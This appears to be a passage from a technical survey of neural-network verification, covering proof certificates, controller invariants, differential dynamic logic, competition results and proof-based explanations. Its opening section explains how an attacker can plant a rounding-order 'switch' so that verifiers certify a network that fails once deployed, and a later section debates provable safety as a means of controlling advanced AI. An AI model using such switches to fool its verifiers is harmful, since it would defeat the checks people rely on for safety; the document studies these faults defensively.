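Exact checking cannot help if the deployed network computes something different from the network that was checked. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, does not imply practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs.

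Their main concern is the order of additions. In exact arithmetic the order makes no difference, but double-precision numbers cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. The nearest representable numbers are 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the computer rounds down:

```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53  =  2^53 − 2^53  =  0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1  =  0 + 1        =  1
```

An attacker can turn this difference into a switch. Let t be the result of this sum, and let h(x) be the correct class's lead over the other classes, which is between 1 and 10 for every permitted input. The attacker changes the lead to

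h(x) − 100·(1 − t).

In exact arithmetic t is 1, so the lead is still h(x) and the property holds. On a computer that adds in the first order, t is 0 and the lead is at most −90, so the network gives a wrong answer for every input. A closed tableau for this network could still contain no errors, because its root describes the exact sum and its conclusion is true of that sum.

A verifier that calculates with rounded intervals would detect the problem if it added in the same order as the deployed program, because it would compute only that t lies between 0 and 2. If it added in the other order, it would compute t as exactly 1 and certify the network. Szász and colleagues built networks with switches that respond to the order or precision of operations, and these caused errors in every verifier they tested. They say that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network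 use different precision, while their own can also work when only the order differs.

The order may even change between runs, because graphics processors divide a sum among many units that work in parallel. A practically sound verifier would have to cover every order the hardware might use, and Szász and colleagues knew of none that does.

A certificate could allow for this with a safety margin. A standard result in numerical analysis is that the rounding error in a sum of n double-precision numbers is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order they are added in. For the switch, this allows an error of up to 4. A checker that applied this bound could no longer conclude that t is close to 1, and would reject the certificate.

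For ordinary sums the margin is much smaller. With a thousand terms of size 1, it is about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision. In single precision it is about 0.06 for a single neuron and can grow from layer to layer, which would make many true properties unprovable. Fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as an alternative, stores every number with the same number of decimal or binary places. Unless a number grows too large to store, additions are then exact and their order does not matter.

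### What a checked tableau would have exposed

The following table applies to a checker that builds the root constraints itself from the network file and the specification. Marabou's current certificates do not meet this condition, because Marabou supplies the constraints after preprocessing.

| Fault | Would the check expose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One alternative of the specification ignored (Troxell and colleagues) | Yes | A branch is missing or open |
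| Wrong bounds for average pooling (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes, if the checker defines pooling correctly | The bounds do not follow from the root |
| Marabou's false answers on tanh networks and transformers | Yes, if a proof format covered these functions | A false claim has no valid certificate |
| Rounding error in the solver | Yes, if it led to a false answer about the exact network | No Farkas vector proves a contradiction that does not exist |
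| Misread network or specification file | Only if the checker reads it correctly | Otherwise the proof concerns a different query |
| Different order or precision at run time | No, unless the root allows for rounding | The proof concerns the exact network |
| Wrong property or wrong model of the system | No | The proof is valid but does not establish safety |

Misreading a file is a realistic fault. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no well-defined syntax or standard parser. Every team wrote its own parser, and these accepted slightly different versions of the language. The second version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. This should reduce misreadings, although if a prover and a checker use the same parser, its bugs can affect both.

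The table leaves out false SAT answers, because the user can detect them without a tableau.

### Proving the wrong property

Even a perfect check of a perfect encoding proves only the specification, which often stands in for a property that is harder to define. In the SafeNLP benchmark, a text classifier should give the same answer however a user rewords a sentence. No formula defines "every rewording", so the benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence, some of them with a language model, and converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The query covers the smallest box that contains all these lists.

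The box only roughly approximates the set of rewordings. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the certificate then does not guarantee how the classifier treats it. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a verifier may report a violation that no user could cause.

A specification can also be correct but too narrow to be useful. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether an image classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for movements that small does not cover a robot driving across a room.

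### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use certificates for much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

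Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that people cannot rely on testing the situations they think of, because they may be unable to anticipate what a more intelligent system will do. But even that system cannot do something mathematically impossible. It could even write the proof itself, since a proof can be checked without trusting whoever found it. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof, and AI tools that extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be easier to verify.

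Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof concerns symbols, and that a conclusion about the physical world also requires an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson does not dispute that a checked proof is reliable. For the harms that most worry supporters of the framework, such as an engineered virus, nobody has a detailed enough model of the human body or could measure everything such a model would need. Dickson doubts that AI will close this gap soon enough to help. A certificate also cannot show that a physical machine matches its description, so somebody has to keep inspecting the machine.

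Supporters can reply that a world model can allow a range of possibilities, as long as the proof covers all of them. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 23 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.9, and about 68 metres if it is 0.3. If a proof shows that the controller always brakes with at least 70 metres left to stop, the car stops in time for any coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9, and nobody has to predict the exact friction of the road.

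On ice the friction coefficient may be 0.1, and the car needs about 204 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but its premise about friction is false. Engineers can choose a sensible range for friction because they know it matters and can measure it. For an engineered virus or a campaign of political manipulation, they may not know which variables to include. A model broad enough to cover every possibility would include some in which almost any action is harmful, so the safety property would be unprovable.

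Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, the certificate no longer applies and a simpler backup system takes over. This would catch some false premises, but not always in time. A car's monitor may detect the ice only when the car brakes, and the backup system then has to stop on the same ice.

The supporters' best reply is that every other method of assuring safety also depends on a model. Results from a test track apply to a public road only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, which a test report may not specify. Anyone who writes a certificate must state its assumptions, so critics can examine them. This is a good reason to prefer certificates where a reasonable model exists. But stated assumptions can still be false, so it does not show that certificates are the only path to control.

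How much Dickson's objection matters therefore depends on the property. Proving that the controller never outputs "accelerate" when the measured distance is below ten metres requires only a model of the computer. The switch based on 2⁵³ shows that even this model can be wrong, but engineers can correct it because people designed computer arithmetic and published its rules. Proving that the car never hits a pedestrian also requires models of the sensors, the brakes, the road and how pedestrians move. Engineers can test those models and state their limits, but they cannot prove them correct.

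## Case studies of controllers in a feedback loop

A proof tree about a network covers a single evaluation of that network, so a claim about the controlled system over time also needs an argument that connects each step to the next.

### From one step to every step

A loop with a single state variable x is enough to show the difference. At each step, the controller N adds a correction to x, and x' is the next state:

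```
x' = x + N(x)
N(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)
```

The property is that a run starting with |x| ≤ 1 satisfies |x| ≤ 1 forever. A person may notice that N(x) is always −0.5x and that every step therefore halves x, but a verifier has to derive this from the phases of the two ReLUs.

The direct method is to unroll the loop, with one copy of the controller for each step. Ten steps contain 20 ReLUs, which have 4¹⁰ combinations of phases. The negated specification for the tenth state, |x10| > 1, splits into two cases, x10 > 1 and x10 < −1, so the full tree has 2 × 4¹⁰ leaves, or about 2.1 million. Pruning would remove nearly all of them here, because the sign of the first state fixes the phase of every later ReLU, but few trained controllers have this property. A tree for ten steps also doesn't cover the eleventh step, even if the tree is small.

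A prover can reduce the number of leaves by proving a lemma for each step. It shows that |x0| ≤ 1 implies |x1| ≤ 1, then that |x1| ≤ 1 implies |x2| ≤ 1, and so on. Each lemma involves two ReLUs, which give four cases, and two ways to violate the limit, so it needs at most 2 × 4 = 8 leaves. Ten steps need at most 80.

All ten lemmas make the same claim about two consecutive states, so a single proof is enough:

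| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | What the phases imply | Range of x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x is between 0 and 1, and x' = 0.5x | 0 to 0.5 |
| inactive | active | x is between −1 and 0, and x' = 0.5x | −0.5 to 0 |
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

No row allows x' > 1 or x' < −1, so each row closes two leaves. For the first row and x' > 1, with f1 and f2 as the outputs of the two ReLUs, the Farkas vector combines the equation of the loop with the equation f1 − x = 0 of the active phase:

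```
1   · loop      x − 0.5·f1 + 0.5·f2 − x'
0.5 · active    0.5·f1 − 0.5·x
------------------------------------------
sum             0.5·x + 0.5·f2 − x'   = 0
```

Since x is at most 1, f2 is 0 and x' is at least 1, the left-hand side is at most −0.5.

The closed tree shows that one step preserves |x| ≤ 1. By induction, every run that starts in this range stays in it. Suppose some run starts inside and leaves, and let k be the first step at which it is outside. Then k is at least 1, and the state at step k − 1 is inside. The step from k − 1 to k therefore leaves the range, which contradicts what the tree shows.

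None of the four kinds of tableau rule can draw this conclusion. A checker for the whole claim needs induction as an additional rule, with three premises:

1. Every starting state satisfies the invariant.
2. If a state satisfies the invariant, so does the next state.
3. Every state that satisfies the invariant has the required property.

A closed tableau can prove each premise. In the example, the first and third premises are trivial because the starting range, the invariant and the property are all |x| ≤ 1. In most systems they differ, and someone has to find the invariant. Reachability without a time limit is undecidable, so no program can find an invariant for every safe loop.

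### Braking distance as an invariant

A positive gap to the car in front at one step does not guarantee a positive gap at the next. A car one metre behind another and closing at 20 metres per second will crash whatever its controller does. The invariant therefore has to exclude such states, even though the gap is still positive in them.

Let d be the gap in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second, and suppose that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared while the car in front keeps a constant speed. Braking from v uses up v²/10 metres of the gap, so a suitable invariant is d > v²/10. If the controller chooses an acceleration a for one second and the cars are still closing at the end of it, the invariant survives exactly when

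d > v + a/2 + (v + a)²/10.

At a closing speed of 10, the controller needs a gap of more than 10 metres to brake fully, more than 20 metres to coast, and more than 25.4 metres to accelerate at 2. With a gap of 22 metres, it may therefore brake or coast, but it must not accelerate at 2.

The safety of the loop now depends on whether, in every state that satisfies the invariant, a single evaluation of the network produces an action that satisfies the inequality. The proof must also show that the inequality is the right one, which was easy here only because the acceleration is constant during each second.

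### Differential dynamic logic

André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic (dL) for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion, and presented an early version of its calculus in 2007 at TABLEAUX, a conference on tableau methods. Formulas in dL contain programs. If α is a program, [α]ψ means ψ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩ψ means ψ is true after at least one.

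| Program | What it does | To prove that ψ is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value e | prove ψ with e in place of x |
| ?Q | continues only if Q is true | prove Q → ψ |
| α ; β | runs α, then β | prove [α][β]ψ |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β | prove both [α]ψ and [β]ψ |
| α* | repeats α any number of times | find an invariant and prove the three premises of induction |
| dx/dt = f(x) & Q | follows the equation for any length of time while Q is true | solve the equation, or find a condition that the motion preserves |

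Most of these rules resemble those of a textbook tableau because they break a complicated formula into simpler ones until only arithmetic remains. In dL, the claim about the halving loop is |x| ≤ 1 → [(x := x + N(x))*] |x| ≤ 1, and the rule for repetition reduces it to the three premises.

The calculus is sound and relatively complete. Relative completeness means that it can derive every valid dL formula from true statements about differential equations. No program can list all of those statements, so Platzer's completeness theorem is compatible with the undecidability of feedback loops. When a safe system has no dL proof, the cause is never a gap in the rules for choices, tests or repetition.

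### VerSAILLE

A dL proof about a network with thousands of weights would be hopelessly long, while network verifiers know nothing about differential equations. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, divide the work between the two with a method called VerSAILLE:

1. An engineer describes a control envelope, a program that allows several actions in each state. For the car it might allow full braking always, and other accelerations only if the gap is large enough.
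2. A dL proof shows that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof supplies an invariant.
3. A tool called ModelPlex derives a formula from the envelope that says which actions it allows in which states.
4. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's action violates the formula.

If the fourth step returns UNSAT, the network is safe in the loop for unlimited time. To prove this, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a dL program with exactly the same behavior. UNSAT means the envelope allows everything this program does within the invariant, so the envelope's safety carries over to the network. An engineer can therefore replace the network without repeating the proof about the physics.

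The query in the fourth step is harder than those in the competitions because it contains polynomials such as (v + a)² and an arbitrary mixture of "and" and "or". A second method, Mosaic, cuts the input space into pieces and replaces each curve with straight lines that enclose it. An ordinary verifier then handles the linear queries. Any violation it reports may exist only because of the straight lines, so Mosaic finds the region around it where no ReLU changes phase. The network is a linear function there, so the general solver Z3 can test the original polynomials with only the network's inputs as variables. This test makes the method exact for polynomial properties.

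### Two safe advisories and six unsafe ones

The main case study is a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It uses its previous advice to choose among networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, who proved in dL that a set of allowed advisories avoids collisions.

Teuber and colleagues considered other aircraft in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below and between 6 and 40 seconds away. As in the earlier work, they ignored the advisory that there is no conflict.

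| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
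| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

A violation shows that the network left the envelope, and some violations, but not all, end in a collision. In one encounter, the system tells the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice to a strengthened descent, and six seconds later the aircraft are dangerously close. When the other aircraft was allowed to climb or descend, the method found violations even for the two advisories that were safe in level flight.

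In another case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because unlikely sequences of gusts could make it fail.

Some steps of VerSAILLE require more trust than others. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, can check the proof about the envelope, and ModelPlex derives its formula by steps that are correct by construction. The UNSAT answer requires the most trust, because it comes from a program that combines the network verifier nnenum, a propositional solver and Z3, and the safety theorem assumes that this combined verifier is sound.

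A certificate for the UNSAT answer would need several kinds of evidence. Proof trees with Farkas vectors could cover the linear queries, and a propositional proof could show that the pieces cover the whole input space. The checker would also have to confirm that the straight lines enclose the curves. Where Z3 ruled out a violation, the checker would need evidence about polynomials, which Farkas vectors cannot provide. The "do not climb" result depends on this polynomial evidence, because the linear queries alone produced false violations.

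### Functions that certify a loop

Control engineers often prove properties of a loop with a function that assigns a number to each state, and they call the function itself a certificate. Three kinds are common:

| Function | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | at most 0 in every starting state, above 0 in every unsafe state, and no step leads from "at most 0" to "above 0" | the system never reaches an unsafe state |
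| Lyapunov function | 0 at the target, positive elsewhere, and each step lowers it by at least a fixed share | the system approaches the target |
| Ranking function | never below some limit, and each step outside the goal lowers it by at least a fixed amount | the system reaches the goal after finitely many steps |

For the halving loop, |x| − 1 is a barrier function, and |x| is a Lyapunov function with target 0. The function |x| is also a ranking function for the goal |x| ≤ 0.1, because every step from outside the goal lowers it by more than 0.05. A run that starts with |x| at 1 or below therefore reaches the goal within 18 steps. Such a run actually needs at most four steps, but a certificate can be valid even if its bound is loose.

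Continuous time has no next step, so the conditions use the rate of change. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) requires a barrier function to be falling wherever it equals 0, so a trajectory cannot leave the safe side.

A barrier function only partly replaces a closed tableau. It can be far smaller than an unrolled proof and covers unlimited time, but it needs its own proof, as do the trained functions in the Cersyve benchmark. The full certificate consists of the function and a closed tree for every condition it must satisfy. Marabou has produced such trees for five of the six safe Cersyve queries.

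Edwards and colleagues train the function and the controller together and pass the negated conditions to a general solver. If the solver returns "unsat", they accept the function, relying on the solver's soundness. One of the solvers they list, dReal, can write proofs.

### A learned spacecraft controller

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies such a certificate to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The controller reads the spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions and sets two thrusters. The spacecraft must eventually reach the docking area, and its speed must never exceed a limit that shrinks as it gets closer.

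Unrolling was not promising, because docking took an average of at least 50 steps in their trials. The spacecraft also tends to approach in a spiral, which makes it hard to write down an invariant by hand. Mandal and colleagues therefore trained a second network V to serve as the certificate. For chosen numbers α > β and ε > 0, it has to meet three conditions:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
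- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

V then never rises above β before the spacecraft docks, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. V has a lower limit on a bounded set of states, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and the spacecraft must reach the goal. In the experiments, β was 1 and ε was 10⁻⁷. At that rate, V would take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0, so the proof guarantees that the spacecraft will arrive but gives no useful limit on how long it will take.

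Training alternates with verification. Marabou searches for a state that violates a condition, and the program then adds points near that state to the training data and retrains both networks. The loop ends when Marabou finds no violation or after 12 hours. The controller has 40 ReLUs and V has 60. The third condition refers to V before and after the step, so its query contains about 160 ReLUs. An unrolled query of 50 steps would contain 2,000 for the controller alone.

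The plain version of this method worked in only one of 25 attempts, and only for the smallest starting area. Two changes made it practical:

- **Filtering.** A few lines of ordinary code fix the value of V in the goal and in the unsafe states, so the network has to learn only the states in between. This extended the method to starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction.
- **Composition.** Each further controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the area that the previous certificate covers. With five controllers and five certificates, the method reached 11 metres in a little over nine hours.

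The proof covers only the moments at which the controller acts, whereas a dL proof would also cover the motion in between. The user must also trust Marabou's answers without a proof tree to check, because Mandal and colleagues ran Marabou with the external solver Gurobi, and Marabou's proof trees come from its own simplex engine. Marabou's developers suspect Gurobi of causing false UNSAT answers in other work.

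This gap looks easier to close than the one in VerSAILLE. The equations of motion are linear, the thrusters' limits are piecewise linear, and Mandal and colleagues already replaced the curved speed limit with straight lines. The final queries therefore fit the existing proof format, and the Cersyve networks that Marabou certified are of similar size. Someone could train with the fast solver and produce proofs only in the last round. Those proofs would be useful because ε is small, and a numerical error of similar size could hide a violation.

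### Lyapunov conditions in alpha-beta-CROWN

The fastest network verifier can check the same kinds of condition. Its input has to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, while the states that a Lyapunov function covers usually form a curved region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* solves this by moving the region into the property. Let the region be the part of a box where V(x) < ρ. The verifier then has to prove, for every state x in the box, that

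V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x' is in the box.

The first alternative exempts states outside the region. The requirement that x' stay in the box is easy to forget, but without it the system could jump to a place where V is small and nobody has checked the next step. A disturbance such as wind can be another input with its own limits, so one query covers every gust within those limits.

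At the target, V(x) and V(x') are both 0, so the condition has no margin, and a method based on approximate bounds cannot prove it there. The tutorial's code example therefore allows V(x') to exceed (1 − κ)·V(x) by up to 10⁻⁶, with κ = 0.1. Over many steps, this implies only that V ends up at or below about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. This verifies that the system comes very close to the target and stays there, which is enough for most machines but weaker than the textbook theorem.

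The verifier gives the user only a verdict of "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", not the division into smaller boxes used to reach it. TorchLean's format for such divisions could record this one if the checker has a sound rule for every operation in the controller, the physical model and V.

### Properties of infinite runs

Some requirements concern what happens again and again, for example that a robot keeps returning to its charger or that every request eventually gets an answer. Such properties are omega-regular if a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences can recognise them. To prove one, a verifier can run an automaton for the forbidden sequences alongside the system and show that the automaton enters its accepting states only finitely often.

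A ranking function can show that a system visits certain states only finitely many times. The function has a lower limit, never rises, and falls by at least a fixed amount at each visit to those states. Murali, Oumer and Zamani (2025) explain in *Control Closure Certificates* that dividing the states into groups and finding a separate function for each is often more convenient, but that simply combining such arguments is unsound. Suppose that a robot moves back and forth between rooms A and B. It cannot make the same move twice in a row, so each kind of move stops after one step if the other never happens, but the robot can alternate between the two forever.

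A closure certificate avoids this mistake by covering every pair of an earlier and a later state, however many steps apart. In the example, these pairs include A followed by A two moves later, and no function can fall from A to A. The certificate is a function T of two states with two conditions:

```
T(x, x') ≥ 0                                 for every x
if T(x', y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0            for every x and y
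```

By induction, T(x, y) is at least 0 whenever the system can get from x to y. For the halving loop, T(x, y) = 0.5·|x| − |y| meets both conditions, so every state is at most half as large as any earlier one. |x| therefore falls by at least 0.05 between two visits to the region |x| ≥ 0.1, so the system can visit that region only finitely many times. However, the conditions involve two or three states at a time, which multiplies the number of inputs in each query.

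Murali and colleagues use sum-of-squares optimization to find polynomial certificates, which are well suited to independent checking. For example, to show that 2x² − 2x + 1 is never negative, the program writes it as x² + (x − 1)², and a checker only has to multiply this out. But optimization programs use rounded numbers, and Edwards and colleagues consider the programs' results numerically sensitive and "generally unsound", so the check has to be exact. The method applies to polynomial functions but not to ReLU networks.

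Wang, Bai and colleagues apply closure certificates to systems with neural controllers in *Verifying Omega-regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*. For noisy systems, they also prove that the omega-regular property holds with probability 1. The "proof certificate" in their title is a function over pairs of states, and a user who doesn't trust its source would still need a proof that the function meets the required conditions.

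### What tools verify in 2026

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition tests programs on complete feedback loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four programs and 12 benchmarks, including cars, pendulums, a quadrotor and aircraft collision avoidance. Every property has a time limit, and the longest is 40 seconds. No controller has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons.

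At each time step, all four programs calculate a set that contains every state the system can reach. This is the chain of lemmas from the halving loop, with a new lemma for each step. Errors accumulate, however, as they did for the recurrent network whose output is always 0. If a method tracks x and the correction N(x) separately, its bounds for the halving loop grow to about ±58 after ten steps, although the real state is below 0.001. The competing programs use much better sets, but accumulated errors can still make them fail.

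The table gives some of the results, with running times in seconds. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 6 s | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 7.6 |
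| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | unknown | verified, 67 | verified, 825 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | verified for a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

The fourth program, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results answer a slightly different question.

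The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the ordinary one learned from single points and the robust one from whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 640 parts for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. Each part would be a separate branch of a certificate, so the training method can affect the size of the proof as much as the number of neurons does.

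Docking remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its curved speed limit. CORA's set of reachable states grew too large to be useful, even though simulations looked stable. Mandal and colleagues succeeded on an easier version of the task. Their starting positions were much closer to the target, and they could retrain the controller until a proof existed, whereas the competition's programs cannot change the controller.

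The aircraft benchmark shows how narrow the time-limited claims can be. It covers ten steps from starting altitudes within a four-foot range, and its networks are smaller than those in VerSAILLE's case study. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the slowest of four descent rates under the least favorable pilot response and found collisions for the other three.

None of the results in the competition's tables comes with a proof that a separate checker could read. The organizers run every program on the same hardware and publish the code so that anyone can repeat the runs. Repeating them would reveal a typing error or a lucky run, but a bug in the program would produce the same wrong answer again. A certificate could settle a conflict in the report, where immrax falsified the attitude control benchmark according to the table but verified it according to the text.

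Such certificates need not be large. A program could record its sequence of sets, and a checker could confirm that each step leads from one set into the next. For the aircraft benchmark, which moves in discrete steps, the check needs only queries about the networks and simple arithmetic. The other benchmarks move continuously, so the checker would also need rules for enclosing the solutions of differential equations, and the proof formats for neural networks do not yet include such rules.

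## Studies of proofs as explanations

A certificate can establish that a controller is safe without telling anybody why. Whether it also helps a person understand the controller depends on what kind of reason the person wants. The toy network with a two-leaf tree shows three kinds:

- **A reason that a machine can check.** The Farkas vector (0, 1, 1, 1) combines three equations into a sum that is always negative.
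- **A reason that a person can follow.** The second neuron receives −2 times a number that is never negative, so its ReLU outputs 0, and the network's output cannot reach 0.25.
- **A description of the mechanism.** This says how the network turns any input into an output. Here it is trivial, because the output is always 0.

In larger networks, a proof that a machine can check and a person can follow may still explain little of the controller's behaviour. Suppose a controller's last step caps its acceleration at 2. A proof that the acceleration never exceeds 3 needs only that step and does not show how the rest of the network chooses an acceleration.

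### Unsatisfiable cores

An unsatisfiable core is a contradictory subset of the constraints. It is minimal if removing any one constraint removes the contradiction. Every closed tableau contains a core, which a program can find by collecting the root constraints that the leaves and lemmas use.

For the toy network, the two-leaf tree gives a minimal core: E2, E3, the second ReLU, f1 ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.25. The core from the three-leaf tree is not minimal, because it includes E1 and the input range.

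In 1991 John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks described a way to find minimal cores of linear constraints by deletion. The program removes one constraint and reruns the solver. If the result is still UNSAT, it leaves the constraint out. Otherwise it puts it back. One pass through the list is enough, but the resulting core can depend on the order in which the constraints are tried. In the toy network, the first ReLU implies f1 ≥ 0. If the program tries to delete f1 ≥ 0 first, it will succeed and must then keep the first ReLU, which gives a second minimal core for the same property.

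### Which inputs fix a decision

An abductive explanation is a minimal core for a single decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines it as a minimal set of input values that guarantees the network's answer, whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. The root of the tableau contains the network, the claim that the answer changes, and an equation for each input, such as "distance = 8". The explanation consists of the equations needed to derive the contradiction.

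Suppose a controller brakes if the distance is below 10 metres or the speed is above 15 metres per second. At a distance of 8 and a speed of 20, "distance = 8" and "speed = 20" each fully explain why it brakes. A deletion program returns whichever value it tries to remove last.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion method to images, with Marabou as the verifier. For each pixel in turn, the program checks whether the answer can change when that pixel and all those already dismissed vary by a small amount and the rest stay fixed. If Marabou returns UNSAT, the program dismisses the pixel. If Marabou finds an altered image that changes the answer, which shows why the pixel matters, the program adds the pixel to the explanation.

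They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), where pixels could vary by 5%, and on traffic signs (GTSRB), where they could vary by 0.5%. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to find one. Anchors is an older method without formal guarantees.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least influential pixels first | 180.6 | 174.77 | 357.0 | 853.91 |
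| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.47 | 383.5 | 814.18 |
| VeriX, influence order, approximate bounds only | 330.8 | 106.11 | 385.2 | 858.39 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.46 | 557.7 | 26.15 |

The best explanations of a digit contain about 23% of its 784 pixels. For the digits, deleting pixels in a random order makes explanations 63% larger. Approximate bounds also make them larger, because the program has to keep a pixel when the verifier returns "unknown".

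VeriX needs fewer pixels than Anchors partly because it guards only against small changes to the image, so explanation size alone does not give a clear comparison. For one image of a zero, VeriX needed no pixels when the permitted change was 1%.

Some of the explanations are informative. One network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Its explanations include the painted lines, as expected, but sometimes also an empty patch of taxiway at the bottom of the image. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest that the network has to check that the centreline is absent there. The explanation shows which pixels matter, but why they matter is the researchers' interpretation.

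The guarantee depends on the verifier being sound, but a certificate could remove this assumption with fairly little extra work. The last UNSAT answer covers every dismissed pixel, so the earlier UNSAT answers need no proof. If no query timed out, a checker can confirm that the explanation is minimal just by running the network on the altered image for each remaining pixel.

Finding explanations can still be slow. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that a method based on a propositional solver took hours, so its developers also tried a solver for integer arithmetic.

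### Compact proofs of accuracy

Abductive explanations leave out how the network computes its answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing the mechanism makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had a single attention head, which sets how much weight each number gets. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

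The researchers first worked out the mechanism by examining the model's weights. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each pairs a program that calculates a number from the model's weights with a mathematical proof that this number never exceeds the model's accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the work of checking it, counted in the arithmetic operations the program performs, rather than by file size. They measured its tightness by dividing the proved bound by the true accuracy.

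The simplest strategy runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A second, "cubic" strategy uses the structure of the model to check far fewer. For the sequence 3, 50, 7, 20, it is enough to check sequences that end in 20 and contain only 50, 20 and one of the other two numbers. If the model is right on all of these, it is also right on the original sequence.

Some strategies produce even shorter proofs by relying on the mechanism. Because the head gives little weight to numbers far below the largest, a proof can treat them together and assume their worst-case effect.

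| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of ignorance, the number of free numbers still needed to describe the model's behavior if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right.

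The averaging trick shows how understanding can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose y is 0 or 10, one part of the model contributes −y, and another contributes y plus an error between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is never below −0.1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, because y can then be 10 in the first part and 0 in the second. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average, y, into the first part, where it cancels the −y and leaves a bound of −0.1.

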